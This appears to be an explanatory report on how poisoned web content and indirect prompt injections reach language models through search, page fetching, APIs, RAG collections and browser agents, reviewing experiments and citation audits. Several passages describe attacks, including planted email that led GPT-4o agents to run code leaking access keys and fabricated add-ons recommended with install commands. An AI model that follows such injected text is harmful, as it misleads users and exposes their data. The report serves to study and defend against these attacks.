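# Where poisoned web content is placed and how it reaches language models

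## How web text reaches a language model

A large language model answers a question using its numerical weights, which its developer fixed during training, and the text in its input. The weights hold nothing about events after training ended, and little about obscure or private matters, so developers connect models to outside text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) dates the technique to 2020 and cites industry reports that enterprise use rose from 31% in 2023 to over 50% in 2024.

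The software that finds documents for the model is called a retrieval pipeline. When it draws on the open web, those documents can include material published by anyone. Much of this is user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages such as forums and wikis that the public can add text to. Someone may therefore be able to influence a model's answers by publishing poisoned content, without breaking into an AI company's servers. Poisoned content is text that its author puts online so that an AI system will fetch it and go wrong. Whether it reaches a model depends first on the route.

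### Routes into the model's input

An assistant that searches the web usually finds pages through a search index. Google describes three stages in which automated crawlers download pages, the company analyses them and stores the results in a large database, and the search engine returns entries relevant to a query. Many pages drop out along the way, and Google does not guarantee that a page will get through any stage. According to Google's guide for site owners, which the trade outlet PPC Land (2026) dates to 15 May 2026, the generative features of Google Search retrieve pages through the ordinary ranking systems. A page can appear in these features only if Google has indexed it and could show it with a snippet, the short extract that accompanies a search result. The model also generates related queries of its own, which Google calls query fan-out, so a question about a weedy lawn may lead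 to separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. As a result, a page can appear for a question that shares few words with it.

Some systems pass only the snippets to the model, while others download the full pages. A poisoned comment deep in a long thread may not appear in a snippet, but a full download includes it along with much other text. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) test the two arrangements separately in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They study deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a report with citations.

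A model can fetch a live page without using a search index. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a tool that lets the model request a page during a conversation and receive its full text, including text extracted from PDF files. If a user pastes in a link, the page's standing with search engines doesn't matter. Anthropic allows the model to request only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier searches and fetches. This guards against a hijacked model leaking private data by writing it into a web address and requesting that address, but it does not vet what the fetched page contains. OpenAI also has a separate agent for page visits triggered by a user's question, and warns that robots.txt, the file in which site owners tell crawlers what they may take, may not apply to those visits.

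Many platforms also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request posts, files or messages directly instead of reading the public web page. Developers often connect models to these APIs with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP brings external sources into the model's context by design, and that agents often treat what comes back as authoritative. Text retrieved this way bypasses web search ranking, so any filtering comes from the platform's own sorting and moderators.

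A stored document collection works differently again. An organisation gathers manuals, policies, support tickets or copies of web pages in advance, and the system searches only those. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, set out the standard mechanism. An embedding model E turns each document D into a vector E(D), a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and does the same for the question q. The system then scores every document by cosine similarity,

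sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1, and returns the K highest scorers. Chang and colleagues use K = 5. A document thus competes for a handful of places, and relevance in the ordinary sense does not secure one if five others lie closer to the question. Zhang and colleagues note that such collections are typically static and that few people can write to them. Outsiders do have ways in, though: *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the product review and the support ticket as examples of legitimate channels that feed a company's collection.

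Finally, a browser agent opens pages, follows links, and operates buttons and forms. According to Google, such agents may work from screenshots, the page's code structure, and the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. Text that sighted visitors don't notice can therefore enter the model's input. The agent can also act on that text, so the harm may go beyond a bad answer.

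### Retrieval and training

The same page may also end up in the data a developer uses to train its next model. That is a separate process, and companies let site owners control it separately. OpenAI, for example, runs one crawler for search and another for training, and a site owner can allow either one and block the other. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

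Training text changes a model's weights. It affects only models trained afterwards, and its effect stays in them even if the page disappears. Retrieved text can influence an answer as soon as a pipeline can reach it, without changing the weights, and its influence ends when the source drops it. Google's *AI features and your website* gives the wait for a fresh crawl as several days to several months, so an index may still hold a false comment after a moderator deletes it. Studies of placement concern retrieval at answer time. For instance, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) exclude training-time poisoning from their threat model in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

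### False claims and hidden instructions

Poisoned content can be a false claim, such as praise for a product that does not exist. The model finds the claim among its documents, treats it as evidence and repeats it. Poisoned content can also be an instruction hidden in a page or document, which the model may follow as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives the developer's directions, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from other content. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a software-security foundation's list of risks, the instruction does not have to be visible to people as long as the model parses it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists possible consequences when the model is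 part of an agent, including suppressed or falsified information, unintended actions and the exposure of sensitive context.

Placement matters for both false claims and instructions, for somewhat different reasons. A false claim must reach the model's input and then hold up beside any accurate documents that arrive with it, so it does best on a site that search engines already favour or in a data void, a topic with little or no reliable content. An instruction does not have to outweigh other documents, but it is hard to get retrieved because a string of commands does not naturally resemble anything a user would ask. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 standard test collections and found that the retriever never returned malicious text that had not been optimised for retrieval, regardless of collection size or query length.

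That result casts doubt on much earlier testing. Chang and colleagues observe that previous experiments often guaranteed the model would receive the planted text, for example by putting it in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email. The same researchers also showed, however, that a deliberate attacker can get past the retrieval barrier. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* stresses that one poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it, and that defences which inspect only the user's message will miss it.

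### The chain from publication to answer

On the search route, six things have to happen before a poisoned text changes an answer. The attacker publishes it. It survives moderation, by people or by software. A search service indexes it. The service returns it for the question, which is the event called exposure. The system selects it from among the results as material for the answer. And the text then affects what the model writes. The overall chance is a product of conditional probabilities:

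P(effect) = P(published) × P(survives | published) × P(indexed | survives) × P(returned | indexed) × P(selected | returned) × P(affects | selected)

Each factor is the chance of one step given that all the earlier ones have occurred. The conditioning matters because the steps are not independent. For example, text bland enough to get past a moderator may also be less persuasive to a model, so a rate measured on text that every moderator would have removed can't be used as the last factor.

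Here is an example in which every number is invented.

| Condition | Chance, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Survives moderation | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Indexed | 0.80 | 0.456 |
| Returned for the question | 0.05 | 0.0228 |
| Selected | 0.50 | 0.0114 |
| Affects the answer | 0.60 | 0.00684 |

The total probability is about 0.7%, although five of the six steps each have at least a 50% chance of succeeding. The exception is the return of the page, at 5%, so the total could not exceed 5% even if the attacker raised every other factor to 100%. Wording the text so that the model always follows it would raise the total from 0.7% to 1.1%. An experiment that starts with the poisoned text already in the input measures only the last one or two factors, so its success rate is an upper bound on the rate outside the laboratory. For a defender, halving any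 one factor halves the total, so the choice of defence depends on which factor is easiest to reduce.

The product understates how much the changed answers cluster, because the first three conditions concern the page and are settled once, while the last three are settled again for each question. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions on the topic. With the numbers above, there is a 54% chance that the page never reaches the index and no answers change, and a 46% chance that it does reach the index, in which case about 150 answers change (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.60). The average is 68, which matches neither outcome. Someone who monitors a system should expect long quiet periods and occasional clusters of changed answers.

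Nor is 0.05 an estimate of anything. Exposure depends heavily on the page, and in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, which altered pages chosen because they recur across searches on a topic, it occurred in 57–76% of runs. They write the chain in a shorter form. Let E be exposure and M the event that the finished report mentions the thing the attacker is promoting. In general,

Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E] + Pr[not E] · Pr[M | not E].

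In their experiments, no report mentioned the promoted item without exposure, so the second term is zero and Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]. This is expected when the name is made up, like the restaurant's in one of their examples. For a rumour already in circulation, the second term would not be zero, and a study would have to subtract the rate at which the model repeats the rumour without exposure.

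Studies also need to define what counts as an effect. Guerra and colleagues separate four outcomes: the answer may use a page's content without a link, cite it (content and link together), list the link alone, or leave the page out. Two studies can report different success rates for the same behaviour because only one of them counts bare links. The chain also changes with the route. A link that the user pastes in skips indexing and ranking, and for a stored collection, the organisation rather than a search engine decides which documents to take in.

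### The attack steps in MITRE ATLAS

Security teams have names for several of these steps. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of how adversaries attack AI systems. ATLAS sorts their methods into tactics (the attacker's aims) and techniques (the means). Three techniques directly concern the placement of poisoned content.

In MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, adversaries prepare by trying to "identify data sources used in retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems for targeting purposes". They may find these sources through public documentation or the system's own answers. In MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, they write "content designed to be retrieved by user queries and influence a user of the ...", with or without a prompt injection. In MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, they inject malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, so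 that it surfaces in later searches. This content may include false or misleading information or malicious instructions.

The wording of *Retrieval Content Crafting* suits stored collections better than the open web, because it requires the adversary to get the text into "the victim's database". An assistant that searches the web may have no such database, only a search engine's index that somebody else maintains. Other MITRE entries cover the remaining routes. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content left where an agent's tools will retrieve it. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers text that an outsider enters in a public application and that an AI system later ingests. Drive-by Compromise, an entry in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), extends an old term for infection by visiting a website to agents that read the web on a user's behalf.

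Defenders catalogue attack steps so they can check which ones each part of a system permits. Ward and Harguess apply this procedure to a generic company RAG system. They define its scope, break it into components and data flows, use ATLAS and an OWASP list to identify threats to each, score the threats by likelihood times impact, choose controls, and score the remaining risk. Putting the steps in order also shows that an employee with upload rights can go straight to the poisoning, while an outsider must find out what the system indexes and prepare content before attempting to place it. Ward and Harguess conclude that a system needs internal access controls and monitoring as well as perimeter checks.

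ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity label. In MITRE's 2026.07 release, all three placement techniques, added in March 2025, are labelled "Demonstrated", while ordinary phishing is labelled "Realized". These labels don't measure how often a technique is used, so an exercise like Ward and Harguess's needs another source for its likelihood scores.

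## Experiments that assume the poisoned page is retrieved

In most laboratory studies of poisoned content, researchers put the text into a document collection or a list of search results themselves, then measure how the model responds. This keeps new falsehoods off the live web and allows every model to be tested on the same pages. However, it doesn't test whether an outsider could have got the text there.

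An early example is *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of indirect prompt injection. The paper classified the possible harms using principles from computer security, and demonstrated attacks on applications built for the study and on real products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. It showed that a model could follow instructions in text it had retrieved, but did not estimate how often that would happen.

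### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how often planted texts lead a language model to give a false answer. They used three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, two from Wikipedia and one from web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with a definite answer, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and added five texts supporting each wrong answer. The system then retrieved the five texts closest to the question and passed them to a language model. With Google's PaLM 2, the planted answer appeared for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, the rates were 88–98%.

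Zou and colleagues ran the retriever, but they assumed that the attacker knows the question and can write to the collection. They argue that when a system gathers its texts from the internet, outsiders can edit Wikipedia or post fake news, and that an insider can add to a company's private collection. The attacker in their main tests could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model.

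Their comparisons show why a poisoned text must both be retrieved and contain the false answer. In the smallest collection, texts that the retriever always returned but that contained no false answer succeeded for 3% of questions. Texts from another method, which the retriever never returned, succeeded for 2%.

The headline figures also depend on the attacker planting as many texts as the system retrieved. Both numbers were five, so planted texts filled 89–100% of the retrieved places on average and the model rarely saw a genuine document. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve more than five texts, the extra ones were clean and the success rate fell. Chang and colleagues later used the same method to plant a single text in the smallest collection, and the success rate with LLaMA-2-7B was 58%, compared with 97% for five texts.

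One planted text can still be enough to produce a false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, to make the attack more feasible and harder to notice, and reports better results than earlier methods. In the PoisonedRAG tests of *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a single planted passage could reproduce most of the successes, and false answers rarely depended on genuine evidence as well. The other four planted texts probably help mainly by crowding out documents that would contradict the first.

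### Frozen search results

Two studies from June 2026 use web search instead of stored collections. In the first, *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) ran 225 queries, mostly in Chinese, through a commercial search service and saved the first ten usable pages for each. The queries asked for product recommendations in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants. In the standard test, they replaced the leading brand on the top three pages with an invented one and left the rest of each page and its rank unchanged. They counted a model as fooled if the invented brand appeared anywhere in its answer.

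They tested twelve models. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are closed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Ministral 3 and three Qwen models have downloadable weights. The invented brand appeared in 13.3% of answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest rate, and 73.8% from Ministral 3, the highest. It appeared in none of the 275 answers based on unaltered pages, so the alterations account for essentially all of its appearances.

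Product type mattered about as much as the model. Averaged over the twelve models, the rate was 23% for phones and computers and 82% for restaurants. Luo and Chen also asked the six downloadable models for recommendations without any web pages. The invented brand tended to succeed less often in categories where those models named the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65). This fits the idea that a false claim is most likely to succeed where the model has little firm knowledge contradicting it.

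The paper's title refers to a narrower test, in which only one page was altered. That page fooled the six downloadable models in 2–27% of cases when it was at the top of the list, but in only 1–4% on average in any lower position. The test covered only the three most resistant categories, all in electronics and home appliances, so one page might fool the models more often on a question about restaurants.

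Luo and Chen's standard test altered all three top-ranked pages whether or not the public could write on them, so it assumes access that an outsider would often lack. By their own classification, 52% of the pages ranked first were user-generated, but only about a quarter of those ranked second and third were. The true shares could be higher, because they counted unclassified sites as commercial. An outsider would often have to publish a new page and use search optimisation to get it ranked that high, which is the route their threat model describes.

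The second study, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), explicitly assumes "placement success". Its 44 English questions concern health, finance, law and consumer technology. The model could search several times before answering. A program between the model and the search service ensured that the first search returned attacker-controlled results, either in first place or in the first three. Later searches on related topics could return them too, while unrelated searches went to the live web. Each model was tested on every question under six attack conditions and one clean condition, for a total of 308 cases per model. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

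The success rate averaged 13.4% across 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacked cases. GPT-5.4-nano, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had rates of 6–9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax-M2.7 had rates of 12–17%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and three Gemini models had the highest rates, up to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3% of cases. False evidence succeeded far more often, in 14% of cases with one source that had forged authority, 25% with three sources that seemed to agree independently, and 37% with three that cited one another. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate with apparently independent sources rose from 39% with one to 55% with two and 77% with three, whereas repeating a single source made little difference. At least for these models, false evidence is the larger danger,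 and a filter that detects only commands would miss it.

Four models appear in both studies, and the results disagree sharply.

| Model | Luo and Chen | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

Language explains part of this difference. When Luo and Chen repeated their test in English on three categories, Gemini 3 Flash rose to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to about 47%, which puts the two models in the same order as in the other study. The remaining gap between 47% and zero may arise because a request for five products leaves room for an unfamiliar name further down the list, and because a model that can search again may find that no other source mentions it. Neither study isolates the effects of these differences, so this explanation is a guess.

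A third experiment controls the sources even more tightly. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, edited one captured page to push a real business to the top of a recommendation list from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5. They succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, but each trial allowed up to 20 attempts with feedback from the model's previous answers. Someone waiting for a search engine to revisit a live page would get feedback far more slowly. Caville and colleagues say they did not test whether the edits would survive live retrieval.

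### The objection from assumed retrieval

Most web pages are never retrieved for a given question, so a success rate measured after the researcher has supplied the page may greatly overstate the danger. Chen and colleagues warn that their own results, which come from a controlled set-up, do not directly predict how often such attacks succeed on the live web.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They ran seven published methods for promoting a product in a shopping assistant's recommendations, each under two conditions. In the first, they held the list of candidate products fixed, as earlier studies had. In the second, they put the altered product description back into the full catalogue, where it had to be found by a search and then ranked in the top five by a reranker, a model that reorders search results. The average success rate across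 the seven methods fell from 30% to 23%, and about a fifth of the altered descriptions dropped out at the search stage.

The average covers large differences between methods. The success rate of plain commands to the model fell from 44% to 15%, because the added text made the description a poorer match for the query. One method rose from 50% to 54% because its edits made the description a better match. Three others had never exceeded 2.5% even with the list fixed, so their failure is weak evidence about retrieval. Yin and colleagues used one language model, Qwen3-8B, and one kind of task, product search.

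Their test may also overstate the attacker's chances. Every product they altered was already among the ten candidates, so they measured whether an established page loses its place after an edit. A newly published page would first have to become a candidate, and its chance of reaching the model could be much lower.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a January 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, tests whether an attacker can get a poisoned document retrieved. They found that unoptimised malicious text was never retrieved, so they gave the attacker one document per question to optimise, with paid access to the embedding model but no view of the collection. After optimisation, the document almost always reached the top five results in seven of the eleven collections. In two harder ones, it usually did so more than 80% of the time. The computing cost with commercial embedding services was $0.21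 to $0.76 per question.

The attack was more likely to fail when the genuine documents closely matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In the largest collection this score averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and could reach 0.82 when it failed. In a small medical collection it averaged 0.64, and the attack never failed. Attacks are therefore harder on subjects where an organisation holds several good documents, and easier in a data void.

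Chang and colleagues also tested the whole attack, from retrieval to outcome. They planted one email in a real archive and asked an assistant ten ordinary questions about the mail, repeating the experiment five times. In a system of several cooperating agents built on GPT-4o, the email led the agents to run code that leaked private access keys in up to 80% of runs. When the researchers supplied the malicious text directly, without the part that gets it retrieved, the rate was 58%. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was higher for supplied text (54%) than for retrieved text (36–42%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few questions, but they suggest that assuming retrieval can bias a result in either direction.

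The study answers the objection only for systems that retrieve by embedding similarity alone, with no keyword search or reranker. The attacker also needs a good guess at the embedding model, because text optimised on one small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. None of these experiments reproduced the ranking and spam controls of a commercial web search engine. The need for a poisoned page to be retrieved is thus a weak safeguard for a stored collection that outsiders can write to, but these experiments don't measure an attacker's chance of placing a page in open web search results.

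### Using a conditional success rate

In the shopping experiment, dividing the successes of plain commands by the number of altered descriptions that reached the model gives a conditional rate of 63% with the list fixed and 72% in the full system. The model was no harder to mislead in the full system, but overall success fell by two thirds because the share of altered descriptions reaching the model dropped from 69% to 21%. A defender who knew only the conditional rate would have seen no benefit from the search and reranking stages, although they accounted for the entire drop in success.

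The rate is still useful for choosing a model if the test resembles the intended use. The table above shows that a ranking from one task may not hold on another, and Chen and colleagues found an even sharper difference between tasks within a single model. GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack on their main questions. But when they asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and planted three agreeing sources, it recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it.

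A low attack success rate does not always mean the model answers well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fabricated add-ons, but with clean search results it also dismissed OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in eight of ten cases. Some failed attacks also influence the answer. When three sources cited one another, Chen and colleagues found that 15% of the answers that did not recommend the target had still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

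A conditional rate is an upper limit only for the text that the researchers tested, in the position where they put it. An attacker who rewrites the text to get it retrieved may also make it more persuasive, as may have happened with GPT-4o and the planted email. A team that tests its own system should therefore send the altered document through the whole pipeline and record, for every question, whether the document reached the model and whether the answer changed.

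## Audits of the sources that AI search systems cite

In an audit, researchers plant no text. They put ordinary questions to a live AI search system, record the pages that each answer links to, and sort those pages by publisher. This gives a rough idea of how much of the system's material comes from places where an outsider could publish.

### The content-injection barrier

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale called the content-injection barrier, which rates how hard it is in practice to publish with the authority of a given kind of publisher. They applied it to questions about political parties, assigning one of three levels to every site except those of the party in question, which they call primary sources, and those of its rivals.

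- **Low:** platforms where users post freely, and sites such as personal blogs where the owner does.
- **Medium:** news media and other companies, which have an editorial process but may also have a bias or an interest.
- **High:** universities and governments, where authors are expected to stay neutral and manipulation is difficult.

To assign a level, the researchers gave two AI models the page's address and its domain's WHOIS record, which is public registration data. They used the models' label for the type of publisher if both models agreed, and chose the label themselves if not. Because the label doesn't depend on the text alone, an attacker can't get a better one just by writing like a journalist.

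The label covers a whole domain, however, so a reader's comment on a newspaper's site would count as medium. Mochizuki and colleagues acknowledge that the scale puts preprints and peer-reviewed papers on the same level. The paper's text also treats one large discussion forum as low-barrier, but its instructions to the classifying models list that forum under mass media. If the models followed those instructions, the published low-barrier shares are too small.

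An outsider cannot always exploit a low-barrier citation. An attacker could post directly on an open platform, but only the owner can post on a personal blog, so the attacker would have to start a new site and get it found. The label also does not mean that a page is false. The researchers did not look for malicious content, and most posts on such sites may be accurate.

### Shares in political answers

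The 2025 study used 20 question templates, half on policy and half on ideology, such as whether a party puts debt restraint before investment in growth. Applying them to nine Japanese and five US parties produced 280 questions. The researchers put each question five times to each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, and collected 4,200 answers on 4 September 2025. They did not publish separate results for policy and ideology.

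*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi et al., 2026) applied the same scale to 3,861 answers from May 2026. The researchers used 33 templates, 13 parties and three invented user profiles, and replaced the Gemini model with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Members of both teams work at QueryLift, a company in Tokyo.

The table gives percentages of all citations. A dash marks a share that the papers show only in a chart.

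| System and country | Party's own sites, 2025 | Low-barrier, 2025 | Party's own sites, 2026 | Low-barrier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | 43.9 | at most 7.9 | 67.2 | 0.1 or less |
| OpenAI, Japan | 63.0 | 7.2 | 83.1 | 0.1 or less |
| Gemini, US | 27.0 | 30.9 | – | 12.9 |
| Gemini, Japan | 60.9 | 19.9 | – | 17.2 |
| Claude, US | 28.1 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Claude, Japan | 60.9 | – | 53.7 | – |

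According to the 2025 paper's summary, low-barrier sources make up about 30% of citations. Only Gemini's US figure is close to that. For OpenAI, the other published US shares total 92.1%, so low-barrier sites and rival parties together make up at most 7.9%. Claude relied most on medium-barrier sites, which supplied 32.3% of its US citations in 2025 and 59.3% in 2026.

The sources cited also varied by party. For the Libertarian and Constitution parties, OpenAI's system drew over 90% of its citations from the parties' own sites in 2025, while the other two systems drew around 40% of theirs from low-barrier sites.

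Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. In the United States, Claude and Gemini took only 0.9% of their citations on the Republican Party from its own sites, compared with about 20% for the opposition parties. But medium-barrier sites mainly filled the gap, making up 78.9% of Claude's citations on the Republicans and 58.5% of Gemini's. The Republicans were therefore more exposed only in the sense that it is easier to place content in a newspaper than on a party's own website. The comparison is also between one large party and a group that includes three small ones. In the 2025 data, both major US parties had low shares of primary sources, so a party's size may explain the result better than whether it is in power.

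The invented user profiles, which varied in political knowledge and ideology, made almost no difference. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.33 in the US and 0.25 in Japan for the choice of system, and 0.02 in both countries for the user profile.

### Scoring a citation's influence

A page can have a link in the answer and still contribute very little to it. Both studies therefore compare the wording of the answer with that of the cited page. They split each into sentences, turn every sentence into a vector with a small language model, and take the closest match:

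score(answer, page) = max over all pairs of sim(answer sentence, page sentence),

where sim is the cosine similarity used in document retrieval. In the 2025 study, 0.9 or more counts as high and anything below 0.8 as low. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues set the cut-offs from sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, which gave 0.90 and 0.80 for English and 0.85 and 0.70 for Japanese.

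Low-barrier pages tended to score low in both studies, and party sites tended to score high. In GPT-5's Japanese answers in 2026, for example, party sites made up 42% of the low-scoring citations and 89% of the high-scoring ones. Claude's US answers were an exception, because the share of party sites was largest among the low-scoring citations.

The score is an imperfect measure of influence. A long page has more sentences to match than a two-line post, so it is more likely to score high. If two pages contain the same sentence, both score high even if the model used only one. Sentences that take opposite sides on an issue can also score as similar because they share most of their words.

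The 2026 study adds a domination score, the share of an answer's characters that carry a given citation. Low-barrier sites accounted for 17.2% of Gemini's citations in Japan but only 9.8% of its domination score. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a similar gap across a broader set of 11,000 real search queries. Social media and forums contributed less to the summaries than their share of citations, by up to 22 percentage points.

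This is a modest obstacle for someone who wants to plant a claim. A product name or a false telephone number takes up a few characters, and the experiments on product recommendations counted an attack as successful if the invented name appeared at all.

### Audits on other subjects

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the summaries that Google places above its search results. The study ran 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 summaries with about 61,000 citations. Platforms for user-generated content supplied 14.2% of the citations, but 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results for the same queries.

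The share was 9% for climate, 11% for health, 20% for technology and 27% for cars, though the figure for cars is based on only 186 citations. Half of the queries were about sport, where the share was 11%, which lowers the average.

On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of search results. Only 3.4% of these extra sources were user-generated, compared with 18.5% of the sources that did appear there, so in this case the wider search made it harder for an outsider to place content among the cited sources.

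Xu and colleagues counted eleven large platforms as user-generated. They excluded Wikipedia because its community enforces editorial rules, and their list also leaves out personal blogs and small forums. Adding the English Wikipedia alone would raise the user-generated share from 14% to about 19%. The two political studies define low-barrier sites more broadly, so their percentages can't be compared directly with this one.

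Other audits' results probably differ largely because the audits use different definitions and cover different subjects. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) attributes 16.4% of citations to social media and independent creators, and 28.8% to news media. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) found almost no social sources in AI search answers to product questions, in comparisons where such sources made up 11–23% of Google's results. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of user-generated pages separately for deep-research agents, which may differ again.

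A list of the most-cited sites leaves out most of what AI search systems cite. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the 25 most-cited domains accounted for 28–32% of citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and 16% from Microsoft's Copilot. Most domains were cited only once or twice. The audit also lists five sites whose 194 cited pages were all rated highly likely to be AI-written. This suggests that a publisher can fill a site with generated text with little effort and still earn citations, though the rating doesn't mean the pages are false.

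Marketing firms that sell services to companies wanting to appear in AI answers publish many counts of this kind. One covers blog posts and "best of" lists, which the academic audits do not count separately. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, the AI marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations in December 2025 and found that blogs and lists made up about 67% of its sources. Ahrefs rated a third of those as low-authority sites. The 67% can include companies' own blogs, so it does not measure the share of sites where outsiders can post. Ahrefs also benefits if businesses believe that blog posts decide what chatbots recommend.

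### Pages retrieved but not cited

An audit of citations misses pages that reached the model but were not linked. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured this gap with 651 questions about US home internet service. They sent the questions through OpenAI's API, which lists the pages each search found, and repeated this 13 times. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 pages it cited were on the lists, so a page had to be retrieved to be cited.

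The missing pages are not a random sample. At the same position in the list, threads from one large discussion forum had 0.30 times the odds of a citation that other pages had. An audit of citations will therefore understate how often forum text reaches the model. To see by how much, let s be the low-barrier share of citations, and let k be a retrieved low-barrier page's chance of a citation divided by that of any other retrieved page. The low-barrier share of retrieved pages is then

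r = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

Suppose 10% of a system's citations go to low-barrier sites, and a page it reads on such a site is 0.3 times as likely to be cited as a page it reads elsewhere. Low-barrier sites would then supply 27% of the pages it reads. This is only an illustration, since it applies one forum's figure to every low-barrier site and treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of chances. But it shows how a system that rarely cites forums could still read them often.

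It is harder to establish whether an uncited page changes the answer. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in Google's summaries and found that 7% appeared in none of the cited pages they could read. Those claims might come from uncited pages, the model's training, or the social media and video pages that the researchers did not extract. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brands ChatGPT mentioned unprompted appeared in none of the cited pages, which they attribute to the model's memory.

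The measured gap between the pages a model visits and the pages it cites also depends on what the provider discloses. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten relevant pages and cited five, while Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's logs may be incomplete. They showed a median of two pages visited and two cited, but 7% of the pages that OpenAI's models cited were missing from the logs, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that the company had trimmed the logs.

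Without logs, researchers have to guess which pages a system retrieved. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues used Brave Search as a stand-in, running their questions through it and comparing its top ten results with the systems' citations. For Claude's answers about the US ruling party, the share of party sites differed by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The researchers take such matches as a sign that the search stage, more than the model's choice among results, determines the mix of sources cited. But this match is weak evidence because those answers cited almost no party sites. For the US opposition parties, the difference was 15.8 points.

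In Chen and Koudas's data, about 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches. Roughly half of the retrieved pages came from websites that appeared in those results, so another search engine may be a usable stand-in for estimating the kinds of site ChatGPT retrieves, but not the particular pages.

### Changes in the mix

When Chen and Koudas put the same question to ChatGPT twice on one day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by 15%, because the model writes new search queries each time. Over 90 days, the pages it cited most within a website also changed gradually. Citation counts in adjacent two-week periods shared 40% of their variation, while those in periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. These figures come from small models and commercial questions written for organisations that use the authors' monitoring platform.

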